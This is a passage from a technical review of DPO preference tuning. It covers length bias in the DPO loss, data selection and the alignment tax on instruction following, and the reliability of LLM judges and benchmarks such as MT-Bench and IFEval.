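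DPO adds up the change in log-probability over every token of an answer, so longer answers can accumulate larger changes. If a chosen answer has 300 tokens and a rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01, the chosen answer gains 3 and the rejected one gains 1. The reward margin is then 2, even though the two answers may be equally good and the model has learned nothing about which is better.

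Kim and colleagues split the margin into a part that comes from length and a part that comes from preference:

$$M=\bar r\,(|y_w|-|y_l|)+(\bar r_w-\bar r_l)\,\bar\ell$$

$\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$ are the average changes per token in the chosen and rejected answers, $\bar r$ is the mean of those two numbers, and $\bar\ell$ is the mean length. In the example, the length part is 0.01 × 200 = 2 and the preference part is 0 × 200 = 0.

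If the chosen answer has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 300, raising every token's log-probability by 0.01 gives a margin of −2, while lowering it by 0.01 gives +2. This suggests that a model trained only on pairs like this could reduce its loss by making all the training answers less likely, including the chosen ones.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a case close to this one in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*. They took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter, and trained an SFT model, Tulu2-13B, on each. They also tried a corrected loss that samples the same number of tokens from both answers.

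| Training | IFEval (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.17 | 55.53 |
| All UltraFeedback pairs | 43.76 | 55.85 |
| Longer chosen answers only | 37.89 | 55.86 |
| Shorter chosen answers only | 6.00 | 54.87 |
| Shorter chosen answers only, corrected loss | 33.93 | 55.5 |

Instruction following fell sharply after training on the pairs with shorter chosen answers, while the knowledge score barely changed. The corrected loss removed most of this damage on the same pairs, so the way the loss handles length must be the main cause, though those pairs may also differ from the others in content. Ordinary DPO improved IFEval by more than six points on the full dataset, which mixes both kinds of pair.

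Some recent recipes divide by length instead. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, uses the mean change per token rather than the sum, so the margin in the 300-token example would be zero. Yuan's training objective also averaged over tokens, and routing accuracy still fell by 30 points, so correcting for length doesn't remove every source of loss. The length effect can also be hard to see during training. According to earlier work that *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews, DPO's implicit reward correlates with length only weakly on pairs like the training data but substantially on the trained model's own answers.

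### Sorting HH-RLHF by risk

Kim and colleagues tested the three features separately. For each feature, they ranked the HH-RLHF pairs by risk score, split the ranking into fifths and trained a separate copy of Llama on each fifth, so all the models in a column of this table were trained on the same number of pairs. Each cell gives the loss in general ability, with the alignment gain in brackets, both in percentage points.

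| Fifth of the data | By prior leaning | By length difference | By word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 (3.33) | 0.38 (3.20) | 0.95 (3.80) |
| Second | 0.37 (3.46) | 0.82 (2.95) | 1.43 (3.93) |
| Third | 0.52 (4.02) | 1.77 (2.26) | 0.73 (3.42) |
| Fourth | 0.84 (3.33) | 1.35 (3.20) | 0.84 (2.61) |
| Highest risk | 3.48 (1.75) | 2.19 (3.12) | 0.85 (1.67) |

Most of the harm linked to prior leaning came from the fifth of preference pairs with the most extreme leaning. These pairs caused a loss of 3.48 points, and the model also learned the least about the preferences from them. Each of the other four fifths caused a loss of less than one point. Loss also tended to rise with the length difference, though less steadily.

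Word overlap did not predict loss. The pairs with the most overlap caused slightly less loss than the pairs with the least, which counts against the idea that shared vocabulary makes training overwrite general skills. Overlap did predict the alignment gain, which fell from 3.80 to 1.67 points.

Kim and colleagues report a single run for each fifth, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little. They also chose to weight positive leanings three to one after seeing how such pairs behaved, which may have increased the contrast in the first column. The gap of more than three points between the extreme fifths is harder to explain by run-to-run variation or the choice of weighting.

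### Less data or better pairs?

BALIGN, the selection method built on these features, rescales each risk score to between 0 and 1, sums them with an adjustable weight on word overlap, and keeps the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest total. Kim and colleagues compared training on this subset with training on all the data and on a random 5 percent. They kept the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of HH-RLHF separate, with about 43,000 pairs in each.

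| Model and data | Loss: all pairs | Loss: random 5% | Loss: selected 5% | Gain: all pairs | Gain: random 5% | Gain: selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, harmlessness | 5.42 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 8.67 | 7.00 | 10.82 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | 1.49 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 8.06 | 3.46 | 8.37 |
| Llama, helpfulness | 5.35 | 2.09 | 0.86 | 3.76 | 3.16 | 4.61 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | 2.31 | 1.13 | 0.38 | 3.33 | 1.92 | 3.39 |

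For Llama, cutting the harmlessness data to a random twentieth reduced the loss in instruction following by 4.34 points, and selecting the pairs instead of sampling them at random reduced it by another 0.15. In the other three rows, the smaller dataset accounts for between 58 and 73 percent of the reduction. Selection had a larger effect on the alignment gain. Llama's harmlessness improved more with the selected pairs than with the full dataset, and Qwen's gain was more than twice what it was with a random sample.

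Llama trained on selected helpfulness pairs scored 1.23 points higher in general ability than Llama trained on a random sample, the largest advantage for selection. Most of that gap comes from HumanEval, where the model trained on selected pairs solved nine more of the 164 problems, adding 1.1 points to its five-test average. Kim and colleagues also tuned their method's settings on questions held back from the same five benchmarks, whereas random sampling has no settings to tune.

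Training on fewer pairs doesn't always reduce the loss, though. Selective DPO, a rival to BALIGN, keeps the pairs that other DPO-trained models most easily get right. Llama lost 5.41 points when trained on 5 percent of the harmlessness data chosen this way, as much as when trained on all of it. The choice of pairs can therefore matter as much as their number, although BALIGN's choice limited Llama's loss on this data only slightly better than random selection did.

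### Instruction following in the same runs

The five-test average hides what happened to instruction following. These are the IFEval scores from the same runs.

| Model and data | Before | All pairs | Random 5% | Selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, harmlessness | 80.55 | 74.12 | 79.34 | 78.63 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | 76.37 | 73.53 | 76.70 | 75.34 |
| Llama, helpfulness | 80.55 | 70.68 | 80.20 | 78.48 |
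| Qwen, helpfulness | 76.37 | 70.38 | 74.33 | 74.36 |

With the full data, IFEval fell by more than the five-test average in every row. The helpfulness pairs caused larger losses than the harmlessness pairs, 9.9 points against 6.4 for Llama and 6.0 against 2.8 for Qwen. These two parts of HH-RLHF are almost the same size and have the same origin, so the comparison is fairly clean. It suggests that safety content was not the main reason for the loss. Most of the loss must come from something both kinds of pair share or from the training set-up.

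Models trained on randomly sampled pairs scored higher on IFEval than those trained on selected pairs in three of four comparisons, and tied in the fourth. Llama's lowest IFEval scores, 68.6 for harmlessness and 68.1 for helpfulness, came from training on the pairs that Selective DPO picked. About 2,100 pairs were enough to lower instruction-following scores by roughly 12 points.

These scores are from single-turn tests, and each comes from one run. Kim and colleagues removed the randomness in how the models write their test answers, but a different training seed could still change a score, as it did in Yuan's experiment.

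### Do the old answers do the harm?

The answers in HH-RLHF come from language models of 2022 or earlier, and a model like Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can usually write something better than either answer in a pair. Training on such pairs may therefore make the newer model's answers worse, which could explain the loss. Kim and colleagues did not test this, which would require training on the same prompts with modern answers. They report that the untuned Llama gave the chosen answer the higher probability in only 45 percent of harmlessness pairs, against 62 percent of helpfulness pairs. These figures are weak evidence about quality, since they compare the probabilities of whole answers, which tend to be lower for longer texts.

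In the closest test, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained the same Llama model on general-purpose pairs from UltraFeedback (*The Delta Learning Hypothesis*). They first removed every answer from models that people rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is smaller and weaker than the model they trained. In the remaining pairs, a weak answer was preferred to an even weaker one. Fine-tuning the model to imitate the preferred answers cut its IFEval score from 78.2 to 59.9, whereas DPO on the same pairs raised it from 78.2 to 81.1.

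DPO can improve a model even when imitating the preferred answers would make it worse, because the difference between two poor answers can still indicate how to improve. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) also found this in mathematical reasoning, where training a model to imitate a weaker model's solutions hurt performance, but training it to prefer those solutions to even weaker ones helped.

In another experiment, Geng and colleagues showed that DPO can far overshoot the answers it trains a model to prefer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally used about six bold section headings per answer, and they trained it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two. It used 4.4 headings after SFT on the three-heading answers and 81 after DPO, when nearly every word became a heading. Training a model to prefer slightly more caution might overshoot in the same way, although they did not test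 that.

Theory gives a reason for the overshoot. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the model that would minimise the DPO loss if the chosen and rejected answers came independently from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, and the tuned model reproduces the chosen answers. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the exponent is 10, so an answer that is 1.5 times as common among the chosen as among the rejected becomes about 58 times as likely relative to the reference model, before rescaling. Real training doesn't fully reach this result, but the formula shows how DPO can move a model beyond its examples in either direction.

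Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen answers matters most, because improving those answers always helped in their experiments, while changing the rejected ones made little difference. Geng and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen answers matters mainly until it reaches the level of the model being trained. Past that level, the size of the quality gap between the two answers predicted the results better, until widening the gap also stopped helping. Pairs from a much weaker model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, still raised the IFEval score of an 8-billion-parameter SFT model from 71.3 to 72.5, whereas pairs from the 3-billion-parameter version raised it to 78.6.

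That model's overall average fell only when it was trained on pairs of excellent answers, in which a 72-billion-parameter model's answer was preferred to one from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Training made both answers less likely, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the trained model was unlearning good behaviour.

So the age and quality of the HH-RLHF answers probably don't fully explain Llama's loss. The UltraFeedback results suggest that poor answers should have led to a smaller improvement, not a fall of six to ten points on IFEval. A more likely cause is how the chosen and rejected answers differ. In UltraFeedback, the chosen answer is usually better in ways that help with many tasks, while an HH-RLHF worker may have picked between two short chat replies for reasons that have little to do with following constraints. The training settings may also matter, because Kim and colleagues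 updated all the model's parameters in steps ten times as large as those in the next experiment.

### Who wrote the answers

A developer can avoid old answers by having the model write both answers in each pair. *CroCo* (2026) compared this with using another model's answers. DPO on self-written pairs improved EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, in 10 of 14 settings. When a smaller model wrote the pairs, scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly, but the model had no large loss of earlier abilities. *InCo-DPO* (2025) also found self-written answers better than those of stronger outside models, and a method that combined the two did better still. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that self-written answers help mostly on tasks with a right answer, such as mathematics, and make little difference in open-ended writing.

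*Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) hypothesizes that a model trained with DPO may fail to learn from answers to which it assigns very low probability. It suggests a short round of SFT before DPO to make the chosen answers more likely.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, varied the source of the answers most systematically, keeping the prompts fixed. They took six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, gave them the same SFT, and ran DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In one version, the model wrote several answers and a reward model picked the best and worst as the pair. In others, the chosen answer came from GPT-4o, a larger open model or the original dataset, and the rejected answer was the model's own. They also drew pairs from pooled answers by up to eleven models.

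For each of the six models, the average score on five general tests differed by at most two points between the best and worst sources. For Mistral-7B-v0.3, the average hid a large drop on MMLU, from 0.47 with the original data to 0.37 with GPT-4o's answers as the chosen ones. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, rose from 0.39 to 0.50 and offset the drop. No other model lost more than 0.02 on MMLU when the source changed.

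Even replacing only the rejected answers with Mistral's own, while keeping the original chosen answers, lowered its MMLU score to 0.40. This is hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' view that rejected answers matter little, though it happened in only one of six models.

The comparison can't show whether there was an alignment tax, because Wang and colleagues give no general scores for the models before DPO. The sources might all have caused the same loss, or none of them might have caused any. Wang and colleagues also didn't test instruction following, which collapsed in Tulu2-13B even though the model's MMLU score barely changed.

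Safety depended heavily on who wrote the answers. Wang and colleagues trained separate copies of the six models on prompts from a safety dataset and had GPT-4o judge their replies to harmful requests. Each model was safest after training on self-written pairs. GPT-4o judged 16 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's replies seriously harmful after training on self-written pairs, compared with 56 percent when GPT-4o had written the chosen answers. Wang and colleagues didn't run the general tests on these copies, so the experiment doesn't show how safety pairs affect general ability.

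Their explanation is that answers from two different sources are too easy to tell apart. A simple classifier could separate GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, and the DPO loss on these pairs fell close to zero within a few steps. The model could have reached that loss by learning to sound like GPT-4o, without learning anything about harm. Wang and colleagues looked for the distinguishing cue in pairs made of the dataset's chosen answers and the model's own. Matching the answers' average length and relevance and cleaning up their formatting brought almost no improvement, so the cue must be something else.

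Self-written safety pairs had the opposite effect in Razin and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because most of those pairs contained two refusals. Wang and colleagues' models had only been through SFT and often complied, so the reward model had both safe and unsafe answers to choose from.

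## How MT-Bench scores a conversation and what the score can show

A loss can show up on one test but not another, as Tulu2-13B's did when it was obvious on IFEval but not on MMLU. IFEval covers only single requests. For conversations, many papers on preference tuning rely on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it. An LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, scores the responses.

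### Two requests and two grades

Zheng and colleagues wrote ten questions by hand in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Each question has an opening request and a follow-up. For example, one writing question asks for an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then asks the model to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

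To do this well, the model has to keep the content of its first answer, make the result still read like a travel post, and apply the new rule to every sentence. It could fail by writing a different post or by dropping the rule after a paragraph.

Other follow-ups are easier if the first answer was correct. One mathematics question gives the function $f(x)=4x^3-9x-14$ and asks for $f(2)$, then asks for an $x$ that makes $f(x)$ zero. Since $f(2)$ is 0, a model that answered the first part correctly can reuse $x=2$, while one that made a mistake has to solve a cubic equation.

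The judge, originally GPT-4, grades each answer separately. Its standard prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and requires a short explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10. For the second answer, the judge receives the whole conversation but grades only the reply to the follow-up. For subjects such as mathematics, it also receives a reference answer and grades correctness and helpfulness. The MT-Bench score is the average of all 160 grades.

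The standard grading prompt doesn't mention following instructions, although the prompt for a second version of the benchmark, in which the judge picks the better of two answers, does. A judge using the standard prompt could therefore give a good grade to a lively Hawaii post in which several sentences start with the wrong letter. Averaging the two turns can also hide a change. If preference tuning raised a model's first-turn average from 7.0 to 7.5 and lowered its second-turn average from 6.0 to 5.5, the overall score would stay at 6.5, even though the model had become worse at follow-ups.

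### How often GPT-4 agreed with people

To check how well GPT-4 judges answers, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, who compared answers from six models. On the first turn, excluding ties, GPT-4 and a human picked the same winner 85 percent of the time, and two humans did 81 percent of the time.

GPT-4 and humans agreed less often when ties counted. On the second turn, verdicts derived from GPT-4's separate 1-to-10 grades matched a human's vote in 59 percent of cases, while two humans agreed in 67 percent and random choice would agree in 33 percent. Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70 percent for closely matched models to nearly 100 percent for very unequal ones. A model before and after preference tuning will often be a closely matched pair, so the headline figure of 85 percent probably overstates how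 reliably the judge can compare them.

Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4's explanations to people who had disagreed with its judgments. These people called the explanation reasonable in 75 percent of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34 percent. The explanations may have contained valid points that people had missed, or they may simply have been persuasive.

### Why it became a general measure, and what it omits

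MT-Bench picked up differences that multiple-choice tests largely missed. The pretrained model LLaMA-13B scored 47.0 on MMLU and 2.61 on MT-Bench. Vicuna-13B, the same model after supervised fine-tuning on user-shared conversations, scored 52.1 and 6.39. MT-Bench also covers many kinds of task, needs no human raters and produces a single number. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues observe in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) that many papers report mainly or only MT-Bench and two similar benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto, and then claim improvements in instruction following, reasoning, accuracy or harmlessness.

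Models with similar MT-Bench scores can differ widely in knowledge. Zheng and colleagues trained one copy of Vicuna-7B on about 3,000 selected conversation segments and another on about 257,000. The two scored 5.95 and 6.00 on MT-Bench, but 37.3 and 47.1 on MMLU. They concluded that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model the style GPT-4 prefers without adding much knowledge, and they recommended using benchmarks like MMLU alongside ones like MT-Bench.

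MT-Bench conversations have only two turns, so they can't show whether a model still follows an instruction from ten messages earlier. Some questions impose strict constraints, like the rule about the letter A, but no program checks whether the answers meet them. The questions are all in English, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they largely neglected safety. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) add in *TURNWISE* that a low score doesn't show whether a model is bad at conversation or bad at the task. Their benchmark, TurnWiseEval, addresses this problem.

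The judge is also unreliable on problems it can't solve, and sometimes on problems it can. In one example, a customer buys five books at \$20, three at \$30 and two at \$45. GPT-4 got the right total, \$280, when it solved the problem itself. When it judged an answer of \$295, it wrote out the correct subtotals of \$100, \$90 and \$90 but added them up to \$295. In 20 comparisons of answers to mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times. This fell to 6 when it first solved the problem within the same reply, and to 3 when it saw a reference answer it had written separately.

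A reference answer helps only if it is correct. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested judges on pairs of answers to difficult questions, one correct and one incorrect. GPT-4o, a later model, picked the correct answer in only 57 percent of pairs, even when the prompt made it write its own answer first. Newer judges can presumably solve more of these problems, but the models they grade have improved too.

### Position, length, style and the judge's own answers

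Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, then asked judges to compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65 percent of cases and favoured the first answer in 30 percent. Claude-v1 was consistent in only 24 percent. The problem almost disappeared when one model was much better than the other.

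The usual MT-Bench score avoids the judge's bias toward the first answer because the judge grades one conversation at a time. In studies that report how often the tuned model beats the original, this bias could create a false gain if the tuned model's answer always comes first, or a false loss if it always comes second. Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. That removes the advantage of coming first, but it also turns many close comparisons into ties, which can hide a small loss.

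*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* tested whether judges prefer longer answers by taking 23 answers that contained a numbered list and adding a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91 percent of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9 percent of the time. The test doesn't cover extra detail that is new but unnecessary, which GPT-4 could still favour. The single-answer prompt rewards depth and detail and, unlike the pairwise prompt, does not tell the judge to ignore length. Since DPO can make answers longer, a tuned model could gain points through length while getting worse at obeying word limits. A model that had learned to answer briefly could lose points without losing any ability.

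Feuer and colleagues tested how style affects scores on Arena-Hard-Auto, where a judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. They altered all of their best model's answers in one way at a time and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

| Change to the answers | Fall in score (%) |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain wording | 8 |
| One important fact made wrong | 13 |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63 |
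| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96 |

The table doesn't prove that judges generally value tone above truth, because the changes are not equally large. Sarcasm affects a whole answer, while one wrong fact may leave the rest of it useful. But scores also dropped sharply for compressed answers, even though the rewriting model was told to keep every factual claim. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), a later study of judges that rate research ideas, also found that general-purpose judges were sensitive to presentation and poor at telling strong content from weak. In preference tuning, a more polished style could therefore outweigh a dropped constraint in the score. Training a model to sound cautious or curt could lower its score and look like a loss of ability.

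Finally, a judge may favour its own answers. Zheng and colleagues compared each model's win rate under LLM judges with its win rate under human judges. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10 percent higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25 percent higher. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some other models, so they did not conclude whether judges are biased towards their own answers.

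A judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) therefore checks each choice against a panel of other judges, and counts it as bias only if the panel prefers the other answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) cites a finding by Panickssery and colleagues that models better at recognising their own text also favour it more. But judges also make mistakes on hard questions for reasons unrelated to recognition. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that accounting for these mistakes reduced measured self-preference by 99 percent on average on a mathematics test, though 7 of 11 models still showed a significant bias on MMLU questions.

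Self-preference could especially distort results when the preference data is synthetic. If GPT-4 wrote or selected the chosen answers, preference tuning makes the model sound more like GPT-4. A GPT-4 judge may then give the model a higher score even if it follows instructions no better. Using a judge from another model family would reduce this risk, but would not remove a bias toward length or polish that both judges share.

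### SOS-Bench: judged preference against concrete tests

Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench to check whether models that LLM judges prefer also do better on questions with known answers. It combines 19 existing benchmarks of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, with 152,380 test items in total.

In one comparison of how existing benchmarks rank eight leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between answers. It correlated at only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with reference answers, which correlated at 0.94 with each other. Eight models are too few for precise correlations, but on these figures Arena-Hard-Auto's judge matched popular preference much better than it matched test performance.

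Next, they measured several models based on Llama-3-8B before and after DPO on UltraFeedback. The first column lists the data used for supervised fine-tuning, and the numbers are changes in points after DPO.

| SFT data | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

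The judge's score rose in all three rows, while the knowledge scores fell by more than their margins of error. A paper that reported only the judge's score would have missed that loss of knowledge. Instruction following also fell for UltraChat, but each instruction-following score has a 95 percent margin of error of about 3.5 points, so none of the three changes in that column is clear evidence of a gain or a loss.

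Feuer and colleagues also asked judges to rate each answer overall and on five separate qualities. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. They take this to mean that judges give style the most weight. But the judge rated style and overall quality in the same reply, so a good overall impression could have raised the style rating instead. Correctness also correlated strongly with the overall score, so these figures do not show that judges ignore it.

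This analysis of judges uses Arena-Hard-Auto, and Feuer and colleagues warn against assuming that every benchmark with an LLM judge has the same biases. MT-Bench grades most answers individually, while Arena-Hard-Auto compares them with a baseline, so these effect sizes don't directly apply to MT-Bench.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) report a more favourable result. They tested ten reasoning models as judges and call them broadly trustworthy in aggregate. Their tasks were simpler, such as rating the sentiment of a sentence or deciding whether an answer was accurate. Even on these tasks, switching the judge model changed leniency by up to 56 percentage points, though accuracy rarely changed much. An MT-Bench score from one judge is therefore a poor baseline for a score from another.

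### How large a change has to be

MT-Bench's 80 questions are a small sample of the questions people could ask. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to calculate the resulting uncertainty. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. If scores vary from question to question with an assumed standard deviation of 2.5 points, then

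$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{2.5}{\sqrt{80}}\approx 0.28$$

The calculation uses 80 questions instead of 160 grades because the two turns of a conversation are related. A model that misunderstands the first request will often do badly on the follow-up too. Treating the grades as 160 independent observations with the same spread would give 0.20, which is too small when the two turns are related.

For the difference between two independent runs, the errors combine to

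$$\sqrt{0.28^2+0.28^2}\approx 0.40$$

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.77 points, on either side of the measured difference. If a model's score falls by 0.13 after preference tuning, the true change could be from a loss of 0.9 to a gain of 0.6, so the result is almost no evidence of whether tuning helped or hurt. If the score falls by 1.0, the interval runs from a loss of 1.8 to a loss of 0.2, and the loss is probably real. Detecting a difference of 0.13 this way would take about 2,800 questions. Showing that tuning did no harm would require an equivalence test like Yuan's, because a small measured change isn't evidence of no harm.

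An experimenter can do better by pairing the questions, because both versions of the model answer the same 80. Suppose a model scores 9, 6 and 3 on three questions before tuning and 8, 5 and 2 afterwards. The scores vary widely within each run, but the loss is exactly one point on every question. Subtracting question by question removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. Miller gives the standard error of the paired difference as

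$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

Here, $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across the questions.

| Correlation between the runs | Standard error of the difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | ±0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | ±0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | ±0.35 |

Even with pairing, a change of 0.13 would be detectable only if the correlation were about 0.97. That is unlikely, because models and judges both give somewhat different outputs each time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that verdicts flipped 13.6 percent of the time on average when judges were rerun at an ordinary level of randomness. Generating and grading several answers to each question reduces this part of the noise. The paired calculation requires the scores for each question or their correlation, so readers can't do it from two published averages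 alone.

Published error bars may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small.

More questions also can't correct for one judge's particular tastes. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, writes the error variance of a system's average score as

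$$V=\frac{A}{Q}+\frac{B}{J}+\frac{C}{QJ}+\frac{D}{QJR}$$

Here, $Q$, $J$ and $R$ are the numbers of questions, judges and repeated runs, and $A$ to $D$ are the sizes of four sources of variation. The first term arises because each system does better on some questions than on others, and the second because some judges score a system higher than other judges do. The third comes from particular combinations of system, question and judge, and the last is random variation. Adding questions shrinks every term except the second. If preference tuning teaches a model a style that one judge scores unusually high, a longer test with that judge will measure the same misleading gain more precisely.

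Anand estimated these terms by having nine judges grade answers from 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt set-ups) from 0 to 5. With 30 MT-Bench questions, one judge and one run, two systems had to differ by 0.63 points before the difference could be distinguished from noise. All 17 published MT-Bench improvements that Anand recovered were below the benchmark's detection limit.

That limit comes from a general grading prompt and a panel that included a deliberately weak judge. MT-Bench's own prompt, scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed for a conventional standard of reliability from 18 to 3. Direct comparisons of two answers, run in both orders, needed only one judge, though a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer was shown first than when it was shown second.

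These calculations don't account for variation between training runs, which was large on Yuan's routing task. If an MT-Bench comparison uses only one trained model, an unlucky run can look like an effect of the data.

### Little room left at the top

GPT-4 already scored 8.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench when Zheng and colleagues published the benchmark in 2023. By March 2026, Graf and colleagues described MT-Bench as one of several multi-turn benchmarks that models were saturating. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models score close to the highest observed level and are no longer statistically distinguishable. Anand found that differences between ten current frontier models accounted for only 1.9 to 4.2 percent of the variation in their judged scores on three of the study's four question sets.

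Many experiments on preference tuning use much smaller models. A model that scores near 6 before tuning, as Vicuna-7B did, has room to rise or fall. One that starts near 9 has little room to rise, and its score can also hide a loss. If the questions are easy for the model, it may still answer them well after tuning has weakened its ability to handle harder requests.

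## Newer tests of instruction following over several turns

Several tests published since MT-Bench score answers with a program instead of an LLM judge where possible, and some use conversations of 50 turns or more. TurnWiseEval compares a model's answer at the end of a conversation with its answer to the same request asked alone. A drop in score after preference tuning means something different on each test.

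### Constraints that a program can check

IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, has 541 single-turn prompts. Each combines a task, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, with up to three instructions that a short program can check. The 25 types of instruction include length limits, required keywords and bans on certain punctuation marks. To check a ban on commas, the program searches the answer for a comma.

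Developers report the results in two forms. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, write them as follows for $m$ prompts with $n$ instructions each, where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the model followed instruction $j$ of prompt $i$ and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Instruction-level accuracy}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_{ij}$$

$$\text{Prompt-level accuracy}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n}s_{ij}$$

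The product is 1 only if the model followed every instruction in the prompt. Suppose a model follows each instruction 90 percent of the time and its failures are independent. With three instructions per prompt, it follows all of them 73 percent of the time. If preference tuning lowers the rate for each instruction to 85 percent, the rate for all three falls to 61 percent, so a 5-point loss per instruction becomes a loss of about 12 points per prompt.

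Harada and colleagues also tested whether an LLM judge could replace the program. They extended IFEval to as many as ten instructions per prompt and scored the same kind of answers with the program and with GPT-4o. With five instructions, 57.4 percent of answers met all of them according to the program, and 81.5 percent according to GPT-4o. With more instructions, the figures fell to 21.3 and 65.7 percent. The judge's figure fell less than half as much as the program's, so an LLM judge could also miss much of a decline caused by preference tuning.

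The program doesn't check whether the blog post is good, or even whether it is about Japan. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also point out in *COMPLEXIF* that the strongest models score close to the maximum on IFEval. The smaller models in most tuning experiments score further from it. For a model that gets 80 percent of the 541 prompts right, the 95 percent margin of error is about 3.4 points on either side, so a fall of one or two points in a single run is weak evidence that instruction following has worsened.

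### When a constraint from the first turn applies in the third

Multi-IF (2024) extends IFEval's prompts to three turns and eight languages, and still checks the answers with programs. Instructions accumulate, so the model has to keep following the early ones.

In an invented example, a user first asks for a short advertisement for a folding bicycle, with no commas. The second message limits the text to 50 words, and the third asks for the word "commuter" to appear exactly twice. The model's third answer is "This light folding bicycle suits any commuter. It folds in ten seconds, fits under a desk, and gives the commuter a quick ride home."

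| Constraint | Set in turn | What the program finds in the third answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commas | 1 | 2 commas | Fail |
| At most 50 words | 2 | 24 words | Pass |
| "Commuter" exactly twice | 3 | 2 uses | Pass |

The answer follows two of the three instructions, and it fails if the test requires all three.

Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) report in *Hy-MultiTurn* that the best model on Multi-IF scored 87.7 percent on the first turn and 70.7 percent on the third. Forgetting may explain some of this fall, but the model also has more constraints to meet by the third turn. It might have broken one of them even if all three had arrived in one message. Separating the two causes requires a comparison that keeps the total set of requirements the same.

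Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting a complete task into pieces and revealing them over several turns. For example, a user might ask for a dinner menu, then mention that there will be six guests, that two are vegetarian, and that the budget is £40. Ye and colleagues put the average loss in performance in this set-up at 39 percent.

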